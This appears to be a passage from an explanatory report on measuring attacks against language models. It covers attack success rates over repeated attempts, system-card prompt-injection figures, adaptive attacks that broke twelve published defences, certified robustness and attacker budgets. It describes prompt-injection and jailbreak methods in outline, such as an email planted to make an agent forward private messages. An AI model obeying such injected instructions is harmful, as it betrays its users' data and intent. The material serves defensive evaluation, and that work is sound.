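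### Comparing attacks at equal budgets

An attack that succeeds more often than another on one attempt may succeed less often over 100, because success rates can rise at different speeds. Feng and colleagues found such a reversal against GPT-4.1-mini. Their fitted parameters imply that the attack with added text succeeded on about 27% of single attempts and the random changes on about 15%. By 15 attempts, the random changes had overtaken it, and by 1,000 they had succeeded on 93% of the requests, compared with 75% for the attack with added text. That attack had a much smaller α (0.16 against 0.37), meaning that it worked very well on some requests and almost never on others.

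Published success rates often come from attacks that were allowed different numbers of attempts. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives 11 attacks the same budget of queries to the target model. It measures the budget in queries because every attack must make them and anyone can count them. Providers also restrict queries through rate limits and account suspensions. Computation would be harder to use because outsiders cannot observe how much a closed model needs to produce an answer.

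The ranking of the attacks again changed with the number of calls allowed. On Llama-3.1-8B, a search attack that uses a second language model to revise its prompts succeeded on 60.5% of 200 requests within five calls, compared with 43.5% for random changes. Within 100 calls, the search attack reached 91.5% and random changes reached 96.0%. The final gap of nine requests could be due to chance, but random changes clearly made up the earlier 17-point deficit. The result also depends on the target model. Against GPT-4o, the search attack reached 85.0% within 100 calls and random changes reached 54.5%.

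Simple attacks did well. Averaged over five models, random changes succeeded on 81.3% of requests within 100 calls, a higher rate than six of the seven attacks that used a language model to write prompts. A set of eight hand-written templates that disguise requests as computer code succeeded on 90.7%. The one model-written attack that beat random changes succeeded on 98.7% and needed only 3.9 calls to the target on average, but it often called its own model many times to rewrite a request before sending it. That suits an attacker with ample computing power but few accounts. Counting calls to the target also leaves out the hours that experts spent designing the templates.

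### Does a successful attack work again?

ASR@N counts a request as broken if any of N attempts succeeds. This is appropriate when the attacker needs to obtain a dangerous recipe only once. It is less suitable when a fraudster needs the same trick to work reliably on a payment service's chatbot every day.

Monteuuis and colleagues describe a prompt that worked in five of ten consecutive attempts, although the attack's published success rate was 80%. They propose counting a request as a success only if all k trials succeed. If a request succeeds with probability p on each independent trial, all k trials succeed with probability p^k, so the expected success rate over a set of requests is the average of p^k.

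In the example with Beta(0.4, 4), an attacker has a 41% chance of at least one success in ten attempts on a request, but only a 0.02% chance of succeeding all ten times. After one success, the chance that the next attempt on the same request succeeds rises from 9% to 26%, because the first success suggests that the request is easy. These figures assume that the attacker starts afresh each time. An attacker who reuses a prompt that worked may do considerably better.

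Their main experiment repeated only the judging. They took prompts from four attacks on five open models and had a language model judge each one ten times instead of once. Requiring all ten verdicts to be "harmful" lowered the success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points, for example from 96% to 80% for one attack. The drop disappeared when they set the judge's temperature to zero, so it came from variation in the judge's verdicts and doesn't show how often a second attempt would succeed against the target model. Part of the study also used only ten prompts, so one changed verdict could move a result by ten percentage points.

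Inconsistent judges are a particular problem for ASR@N, because one mistaken verdict is enough to count a request as broken. If a judge wrongly labels one harmless answer in 1,000 as harmful, and its mistakes are independent, a model that never gives a harmful answer will appear to have an ASR@1000 of 63%. Testers can reduce this error by having a person or a second judge check every apparent success.

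### Forecasting from the most dangerous queries

A developer may also want to know whether a model that behaved well in a small trial will fail when millions of people use it. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) addresses this using each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model responds to it with a specified behaviour. A probability too small to show up in a test can still matter across many queries. If each of a million queries has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a dangerous answer, there is a 63% chance that at least one will.

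A language model assigns a probability to every word fragment it might write, so a developer with access to these probabilities can calculate how likely a specified harmful text is without waiting for the model to produce it. Jones and colleagues did this for most of their experiments.

They then looked at how the highest probabilities grow with the number of queries. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n reaches. They found that −log Q(n) falls approximately as a power of n. For example, suppose Q(100) is 10⁻⁶ and Q(1,000) is 10⁻⁴. Then −log₁₀ Q(n) has fallen from 6 to 4, or by a third. If it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in n, Q(10,000) is about 0.2% and Q(100,000) about 1.7%. They fitted the curve to the ten highest probabilities in the test.

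The main tests used 100,000 model-written queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When 900 queries were used to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the settings tested, 72% were. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts were far off. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries.

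Feng and colleagues extrapolate to more attempts on the same requests, so their results depend on the requests that are hardest to break. Jones and colleagues extrapolate to more queries, so their results depend on the few queries most likely to cause harm. Both methods require test queries from the same distribution as later queries. Jones and colleagues state that their misuse forecasts concern adversaries who do not adapt.

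### System cards that count attempts

Developers publish a system card with a new model, describing its tests and safeguards. Some cards now report how attack success grows with the number of attempts, mainly for prompt injection. In this attack, an attacker hides an instruction in material that an AI agent will read, such as an email telling the agent to forward its user's private messages. The attacker can easily make many attempts by sending the same email to a thousand people.

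The security company Gray Swan tested prompt injections against Claude Opus 4.5 and found that they succeeded 4.7% of the time after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. In its May 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic also covers 1, 10 and 100 attempts, and explains that success is partly a matter of chance, so repetition can make it more likely. VentureBeat compared four developers that spring and found that only Anthropic showed how success rose over repeated attempts. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 gave a single score.

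Results from several cards show how badly the formula with equal p can fail.

| Model and test | Success per attempt | Attempts | Prediction with equal p | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan test | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, computer use | 17.8% | 200 | 100% | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 200 | 67% | 33% (13 of 40 scenarios) |
| Claude Opus 5, computer use | 0.54% | 200 | 66% | 7% (1 of 14 scenarios) |

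VentureBeat took the Opus 4.6 figures from the model's February 2026 card. They are for the model without extra safeguards; with safeguards, the measured rate was 57.1%. The Opus 5 figures come from the card Anthropic published in July 2026. In the computer-use test, about 15 of 2,800 attempts succeeded, all in the same scenario. Someone who knew only the 0.54% success rate would have expected at least one attack to succeed in nine of the 14 scenarios. The measured rates are also imprecise because there were so few scenarios.

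By July, Anthropic had retired the test with 100 attempts because its models had been at or near the best possible score for several releases. The replacement uses newer attacks and stops at 15 attempts. Opus 5's attack success rate on it was 0.2% after one attempt and 2.0% after 15. In September, Anthropic reported rates for Claude Fable 5.1 of 0.1% after one attempt, 0.7% after ten and 1.0% after 15 on an enlarged version of this test. Opus 5's rate after 15 attempts was 4.8% on the enlarged version, up from 2.0% in July. The model was the same, but the test had nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, and it now ran with filters that pass some requests to an older model.

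### Attackers who learn between attempts

Equal p and the Beta law both treat the attempts on a request as independent draws with a fixed chance of success. This is still a model of random failure, with more draws and chances that differ between requests. It suits a script that repeats the same attempt, but an attacker who learns from each refusal changes the chance of success from one attempt to the next. The fraudster did this by timing refusals to find the one payment amount that the service wrongly approved.

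A tester can still measure ASR@N for an attacker who learns, as He and colleagues did for the search attack. But the tester cannot safely fit the Beta law to the first few attempts and extrapolate, because the attacker may be working out what to try next during a long run of failures.

The September card shows how much a better attacker can change the result. Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios, then trained a stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks. Both versions made 200 attempts at each of the same scenarios.

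| Model | Success per attempt, earlier attacker | Success per attempt, stronger attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% |

More attempts by the earlier attacker would have made the 2.68% estimate more precise, but would not have shown that a better attack could succeed nine times in ten. The ranking of the two models also reversed. Here the learning took place in training, before the 200 attempts began, but an attacker who learned during the attempts would also invalidate the forecast.

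The figures for Fable 5.1 partly reflect the older Claude Opus 4.8, because safety filters passed many requests to that model. All the successful attacks came through Opus 4.8, and the stronger attacker never succeeded on the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. Anthropic considers the test highly permissive because the attacker trained on the same scenarios used to score it. An additional safeguard that inspects incoming material reduced the stronger attacker's success rate to 12.80% against Fable 5.1 and 18.21% against Opus 5.

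Defenders can also learn between attempts. Anthropic notes that repeated attempts make detection more likely, and a provider that notices a successful prompt can block it before the attacker reuses it. If the test leaves out detection and blocking, ASR@1000 may overstate what a clumsy attacker could achieve, even though it understates the danger from an attacker who learns.

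## What an adversarial test must specify and what it can show

Testers attack a system partly to learn about attacks they have not tried. Whether they can generalize from a result to those attacks depends on whether the tested attack succeeded and how precisely they describe the attacker.

### Lower and upper bounds

A successful attack sets a lower bound on the worst-case loss. If a tester gets the payment service to approve one fraudulent payment of £500, the worst-case loss per payment is at least £500, however many later attacks fail. An upper bound requires an argument that covers every attack the threat model permits. The service rejects any amount above £10,485.76, so if that check always works, no single payment can cause a larger loss. Testers can raise the lower bound by finding attacks that cause larger losses, and engineers can reduce the upper bound by lowering the payment limit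 or proving more about the software.

A failed attack changes neither bound because it shows only what one attacker achieved with one method and one budget, and the next attacker may be different.

Attacks also fail for reasons unrelated to the defence. Sabre, a defence for image classifiers, appeared to cut the success rate of the best attacks from 29% to 11%. According to *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024), a bug in the test code had hidden the gradients that the attacks needed. Correcting one line reduced the classifier's accuracy under attack to 0%. Sabre's designers then added a component with a second bug, and correcting another line reduced the accuracy to below the baseline.

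*RAISED* (2026), which presents a method for training AI agents to ignore planted instructions, reports tests with an attack program that learns from its successes. Against most combinations of model and defence, the program never succeeded, so it had nothing to learn from. The paper therefore does not count these runs as evidence of robustness, and it limits its claims to attacks written without reference to the defended model.

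### Guarantees against every permitted attack

A robustness certificate is a proof that no permitted change to an input will change a classifier's answer. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) gives the formal condition. For a classifier f, an input x and a set B(x) of permitted versions of that input,

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in B(x).

The certificate doesn't show that the answer is right. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs for which the classifier's answer is both correct and provably stable. If certified accuracy is 60%, attackers limited to B(x) can cause errors on at most 40% of the test inputs.

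Randomised smoothing produces such certificates for any classifier. It adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to many copies of the input, classifies each copy and returns the majority answer. Suppose a share p of the noisy copies get the winning label. An attacker who moves the input by a distance δ moves the whole cloud of copies, but the old and new clouds overlap, so the share cannot fall below

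Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − δ/σ).

This stays above one half, and the majority answer stays the same, as long as δ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). The half-space example gave the same formula for the distance to the nearest error, but only as an estimate for the original classifier. For the majority vote, this distance is guaranteed.

The share p must be estimated from a sample. If 200 noisy copies all get the same label, the 3/n rule gives a lower bound of 98.5% on p with 95% confidence. With σ = 0.25, the certified distance is then 0.54. More copies would allow a larger distance but require more computing for every input.

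*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) applies the method to a language model that looks for attacks in network traffic. In every case, the model's measured robustness was higher than its certified accuracy, by up to 30 percentage points. The true worst case need not lie between the two figures, because they cover different attacks. The certificate covers attacks that move a traffic record up to a set total distance, while the tested attacks could change every feature of the record by up to a set amount. In a record with 64 features, changing each by 0.1 moves the record a distance of 0.8, well outside a certified distance of 0.1. The comparison is a check for obvious mistakes, as the paper acknowledges, and gives no guarantee against the tested attacks.

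Other certificates are also narrow. In *yet another broken defense*, Carlini describes the usual claim for image classifiers, which covers an attacker who can change every pixel by no more than a set amount. It does not cover an attacker who rotates the picture or puts a sticker on the object. For language models, even defining a small change is hard. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) points out that adding Gaussian noise to words makes little sense because they come from a fixed vocabulary.

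Some defences for text therefore hide parts of the input at random. Suppose an AI agent has 20 stored notes relevant to a yes-or-no question. It answers the question many times, each time using three notes picked at random, and takes the majority answer. An attacker who controls two of the notes can affect 28% of the votes, because the other 72% use only clean notes. If the right answer would otherwise get at least 79% of the votes, it wins whatever the attacker writes. An attacker who controls four notes can affect 51% of the votes, so even a unanimous vote for the right answer would no longer guarantee that it wins.

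*SMSR* (2026) uses an argument of this kind to protect an agent's memory, assuming that the attacker controls a limited number of the entries the agent might retrieve. In its model, the agent writes a new entry after each interaction, so an operator who relies on the certificate also needs a way to stop one attacker from creating many entries.

Cryptographers make claims about a much wider class of attackers. A typical definition of security covers every attack that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the key length. Cryptographers then prove that any such successful attack could be used to solve a problem they believe to be hard, such as factoring very large numbers. The guarantee holds only if the problem is in fact hard, and it does not cover flaws in the implementation. Attackers have repeatedly broken implementations of the RSA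 cipher without a fast way to factor, for instance by timing the computer's operations or exploiting badly generated random numbers.

### Twelve defences and an attacker who moves second

Most defences for language models have no certificate or proof, so the evidence for them consists of failed attacks. A fixed test uses attacks written without reference to the defence. In an adaptive test, the attacker can study the defence and revise each attempt.

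Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, ran adaptive tests on 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The researchers came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations. All their attacks repeat the same loop: propose some attempts, score them, select the best and use them to guide the next round. They used four families of attack:

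- Gradient attacks use the model's internals to calculate which changes of wording should help.
- Reinforcement learning trains a language model to write attacks, using the scores as rewards.
- Search attacks ask a language model to rewrite the most successful earlier attempts.
- Human attackers, more than 500 of them, took part in an online contest.

The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of the 12 defences. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

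| Defence | How it works | Adaptive attack | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | Search | above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after untrusted text | Search | above 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimised prompt | Reinforcement learning | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on attacks | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on attacks | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
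| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on attacks | Search | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filter text with a separate detector | Search | above 90% |
| PIGuard | Filters text with a separate detector | Search | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent twice and compares its actions | Search | 95% |

(The twelfth, Data Sentinel, needs a different measure. The attack made the model do the attacker's task instead of the user's, with over 80% accuracy.)

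The two defences at the top of the table rely on prompts alone. The fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated tasks for AI agents, succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, while the search attack succeeded over 95% of the time. Knowledge of the defence can also matter. Against MELON, the search attack succeeded 76% of the time without being designed for that defence, and 95% of the time when the attacker knew exactly how MELON worked.

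These rates can't be used to rank the defences, because Nasr and colleagues chose whichever attack they thought most likely to work on each defence, and the benchmarks differed. They also gave the attacker plenty of computing power and did not set out to measure the resources an attack would need. When they attacked the filters, the search program had access to each filter's confidence score, which many real attackers would not have.

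In a selected subset of cases, the human contestants together succeeded in all of them, while the search attack succeeded in 69%. This supports including people in tests, but the effort was unequal, with hundreds of contestants compared to one program. The main conclusion doesn't depend on such comparisons, because one successful attack is enough to show that a defence can fail.

### Later tests of the same kind

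Several groups tested defences against adaptive attackers in 2026, with more encouraging results. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) examined Progent, a program that checks an agent's actions against a list of permitted ones before they take effect. The researchers work for LaunchSafe, which builds tools on the same principle. Standard attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% with it. An attack designed to trick the language model that updates Progent's list succeeded 2.6% of the time.

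An attacker who knows the defence can fall back on the standard attack, so an adaptive rate below the standard one means that the testers had not found the best attack. Using the better of their two attacks in each of the three applications would have given 4.8%. They recognise that the low figure may reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defence. With Progent, the agent completed only 27% of users' tasks while under attack, down from 45%.

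*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes RETA, a defence that trains agents to check whether each action follows from the user's request. The paper tests RETA against six adaptive attacks, including a search with the settings that Nasr and colleagues had used. The search did best, but it succeeded in only three of 40 cases on one model and two of 40 on the other. When not under attack, the first model completed 59 of 97 ordinary tasks with RETA and 60 without it.

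RETA's low rates are less impressive given the other results in the same test. Attacks succeeded on average only 12.5% of the time against MetaSecAlign, which Nasr and colleagues had broken 96% of the time, and only 32% of the time against the undefended model. Either the attacks were weaker than those of Nasr and colleagues, or the small models often failed to carry out the attacker's task. Three successes in 40 cases are also compatible with a true rate of up to about 20%.

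*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a longer test, in which an AI agent that learned from earlier rounds made more than 20,000 attacks on nine arrangements of defences. Every arrangement that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke, but ordinary program code that checked each response before sending it leaked no secrets in 15,000 attacks. The 3/n rule cannot be used to infer a leak rate below 0.02% from this result, because the attacks evolved from one another and one new way of disguising a secret could defeat the check every time.

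A failed attack shows only the limits of the attacker who made it. The clearest evidence for this comes from Google DeepMind. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) had 16 AI agents share notes while they searched for text that would make a target model take an action unrelated to the user's request. They gave every attacker the same 100 scenarios and varied the model that ran the agents.

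| Attacking model | Queries per scenario | Success against Gemini 3.8 Flash | Success against Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 150 | 24% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 150 | 23% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 150 | 27% | 0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 150 | 66% | 13% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 320 | 90% | 34% |

A tester with only the three weaker attackers would have seen no success against Gemini 4 Argon in 100 scenarios. By the 3/n rule, that result supports a success rate below 3% for the same attacker on similar scenarios. A better attacker with a larger budget reached 34%. Kurakin and colleagues turned off the protections outside the model and used harmless actions as goals, so these rates do not apply to Google's products as customers use them.

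Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, found a similar effect with an older target, GPT-5, when they looked for injected text that would work across many tasks. Attacks succeeded 0.4% of the time when GPT-5-mini wrote the text and 4.7% of the time when GPT-5 wrote it. Text optimised on small open models succeeded less than 1% of the time.

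### What a success rate estimates

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, ask when two attack success rates can be meaningfully compared. They treat a measured rate as an estimate of a fixed quantity α, the probability that an attack achieves its goal. α depends on the success criteria, the distribution of goals, conditions such as the attacker's access and resources, and how the testers combine several attempts at one goal.

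A fair comparison requires that the two values of α describe comparable things and that each measured rate be a valid estimate of its own α. A medical trial that compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one would fail the first requirement, no matter how many patients took part.

Published comparisons of jailbreaks have made the same kind of mistake. In one, a method that varies a model's sampling settings had a success rate of 89%, against 31% for a gradient attack. The first method generated 392 answers to each request and picked the most promising, while the gradient attack generated one. A request that succeeds 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent attempts, so the extra attempts could explain much of the gap.

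Chouldechova and colleagues reran the sampling method on two older open models. The success rate of a single attempt stayed at about 20% under most settings. The best-of-49 rate rose with temperature because more requests then had at least a small chance of success. In another experiment, they sent one of these models unaltered harmful requests and sampled 50 answers to each at a high temperature. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had reached 88% on the same model with about 50 attempts. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are not exactly comparable, but they suggest that most of the jailbreak method's success came from repeated attempts.

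The list of goals can also make a rate misleading. The earlier study's 160 "harmful" requests included one for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues considered only one of its ten requests about political activities a clear violation of OpenAI's policy. A model that answers the other nine may look unsafe without doing anything seriously wrong.

A faulty judge can create a difference between two equally safe systems. Let TPR be the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. For single attempts, the expected measured rate is

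TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

Suppose attacks succeed half the time on both systems, and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each. On system A its TPR is 76% and its FPR is 16%, so the measured rate is 46%. On system B they are 90% and 30%, and the measured rate is 60%. Testers who know both error rates for each system can reverse the formula and recover the true 50%:

α = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

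Errors of this size occur in practice. Hofer and colleagues compared a language-model judge with AgentDojo's automatic checks of what the agent did. The judge correctly labelled every successful attack but also counted many failures as successes. Its published error rates imply that it would have produced an attack success rate of about 98% instead of 51% for a small open model, and 20% instead of 6% for GPT-5. Hofer and colleagues used the judge only to guide the search and took their results from the automatic checks.

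Comparing defences on equal terms can conflict with adapting the attack to each one. *AgentSecBench* (2026) gives every defence the same attack, on the grounds that a comparison means little if one faces a stronger attack than another. But an identical attack cannot adapt to any of them. Testers can instead equalise the attacker's resources and let the attacks differ. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) gives competing attacks the same access and number of queries, and *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) trains a separate attacker against each defended model.

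### How strong should the attacker be?

Nasr and colleagues assume a powerful attacker to test whether a defence works at all, rather than whether one particular attacker has the resources to break it. They accept that security can depend on how much computation an attack needs, but only if that amount is beyond current technology. For example, trying every 128-bit key at a trillion keys a second would take about 10¹⁹ years. They do not consider a defence secure if a cluster of graphics processors can break it in 24 hours.

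Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, reply that real attackers have limited budgets and choose attacks that are profitable. They think a defender should aim to make attacks too expensive for realistic attackers rather than to achieve perfect robustness. Cryptographers call the computation needed for a breach the work factor, and they propose a similar measure for language models, which is the number of arithmetic operations an attack needs to succeed on half of a list of requests.

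This measure distinguishes models with similar attack success rates. A simple attack using ready-made templates succeeded within ten attempts on 98% of requests to a 3-billion-parameter model and 94% of requests to a related 7-billion-parameter model. Reaching a 50% success rate took 13.4 trillion operations on the smaller model and 22.8 trillion, or 70% more, on the larger one.

Some of that increase occurs because a larger model uses more operations to write any answer, not because it is more resistant. The count also includes the judge's operations. For a model with half a billion parameters, reaching 50% took 8.2 trillion operations, but the model needs only about 0.3 trillion to write a typical answer, so most of the total must have come from the judge. A real attacker could do the judge's work by reading the answers. The amount of money the attacker spends would be a better guide to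 whether an attack is profitable.

Testing with a limited set of attacks can also mislead testers about whether a change made a model safer. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared a model with a version that had received extra safety training. In the version with extra training, the gradient attack's success rate rose from 36% to 67%, but an attack that rewrites its prompts fell from 98% to 75%. A tester who used only the gradient attack would have concluded that the safety training had made the model easier to attack.

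How strong the attackers in a test should be depends on the decision it informs. An operator who wants to claim that no email can trick an agent needs the strongest attackers available, and one successful attack refutes the claim. An operator choosing between two defences that can both fail needs to know how much effort it takes to break each one, which a test that gives attackers unlimited resources doesn't measure. Since later attackers can reuse a published attack, it is sensible to have strong attackers find a working attack first, and then measure the least effort needed to repeat it.

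### A test report for one system

Suppose the payment service introduces an AI agent that reads customers' emails and can issue refunds. A separate program, which takes no instructions from emails, limits each refund to £500 and the agent's total refunds to £20,000 a day. The operator's report on the agent might contain the following entries, all of them invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | The refund agent as customers will use it, with all filters on |
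| Random-failure figure | No wrong refunds in 3,000 emails sampled from normal traffic, so a failure probability below 0.1% with 95% confidence |
| Goal | A refund for an order that does not qualify, in each of 50 scenarios |
| Access | The attacker can send emails and see replies and refunds, but not the model's parameters or the filters' scores |
| Knowledge of the defence | A full description of the filters and the agent's instructions, but no passwords |
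| Budget | 200 emails per scenario, two experts for five days in total, and £2,000 of computing |
| Adaptation | The attacker can revise each email after seeing the last reply, and reuse successful methods in later scenarios |
| Judging | Payment records show whether a refund went out, and two employees confirm that the order did not qualify |
| Aggregation | A scenario counts as broken if at least one of its emails succeeds |
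| Stopping rule | Each scenario ends at its first success or after 200 emails, and the test ends after all 50 scenarios |
| Result of fixed attacks | No scenarios broken by 20 published attacks |
| Result of adaptive attacks | 9 of 50 scenarios broken (18%) |
| Ordinary service | The agent handles 94% of genuine refund requests correctly, compared with 95% without the filters |

The budget has three parts because each limits a different kind of attacker. *AdversariaLLM* (2025) recommends recording queries, elapsed time and computation separately. The table includes a row on ordinary service because an agent could fully prevent this attack by refusing every refund, but it would then be useless to customers.

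Without the row on adaptation, the result could be impossible to interpret. Kurakin and colleagues tested Gemini 3.8 Flash with an attacker that started without any ready-made strategies. Within 150 queries per scenario, it succeeded in 65% of scenarios when it could not carry lessons from one scenario to the next, and in 95% when it could. The stopping rule matters too, because ending their attack on Gemini 4 Argon at 150 queries would have lowered the reported success rate from 34% to 13%.

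The refund agent's two main figures are compatible. Fewer than one ordinary email in 1,000 leads to a wrong refund, while an adaptive attacker with 200 carefully chosen emails succeeds in about one scenario in five. With only 50 scenarios, the 95% confidence interval for the attacker's success rate is wide, from 9% to 31%. The interval accounts for chance in the choice of scenarios, but not for the possibility of a better attacker.

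Suppose the testers resend one of the successful emails from new accounts and collect 30 refunds of £500 in a day. The worst-case daily loss is then at least £15,000, and at most £20,000 if the separate program enforces its limit. Further attacks could raise the lower bound by only £5,000, so if the operator cannot afford to lose £15,000 in a day, it should reduce the daily limit before paying for more tests.
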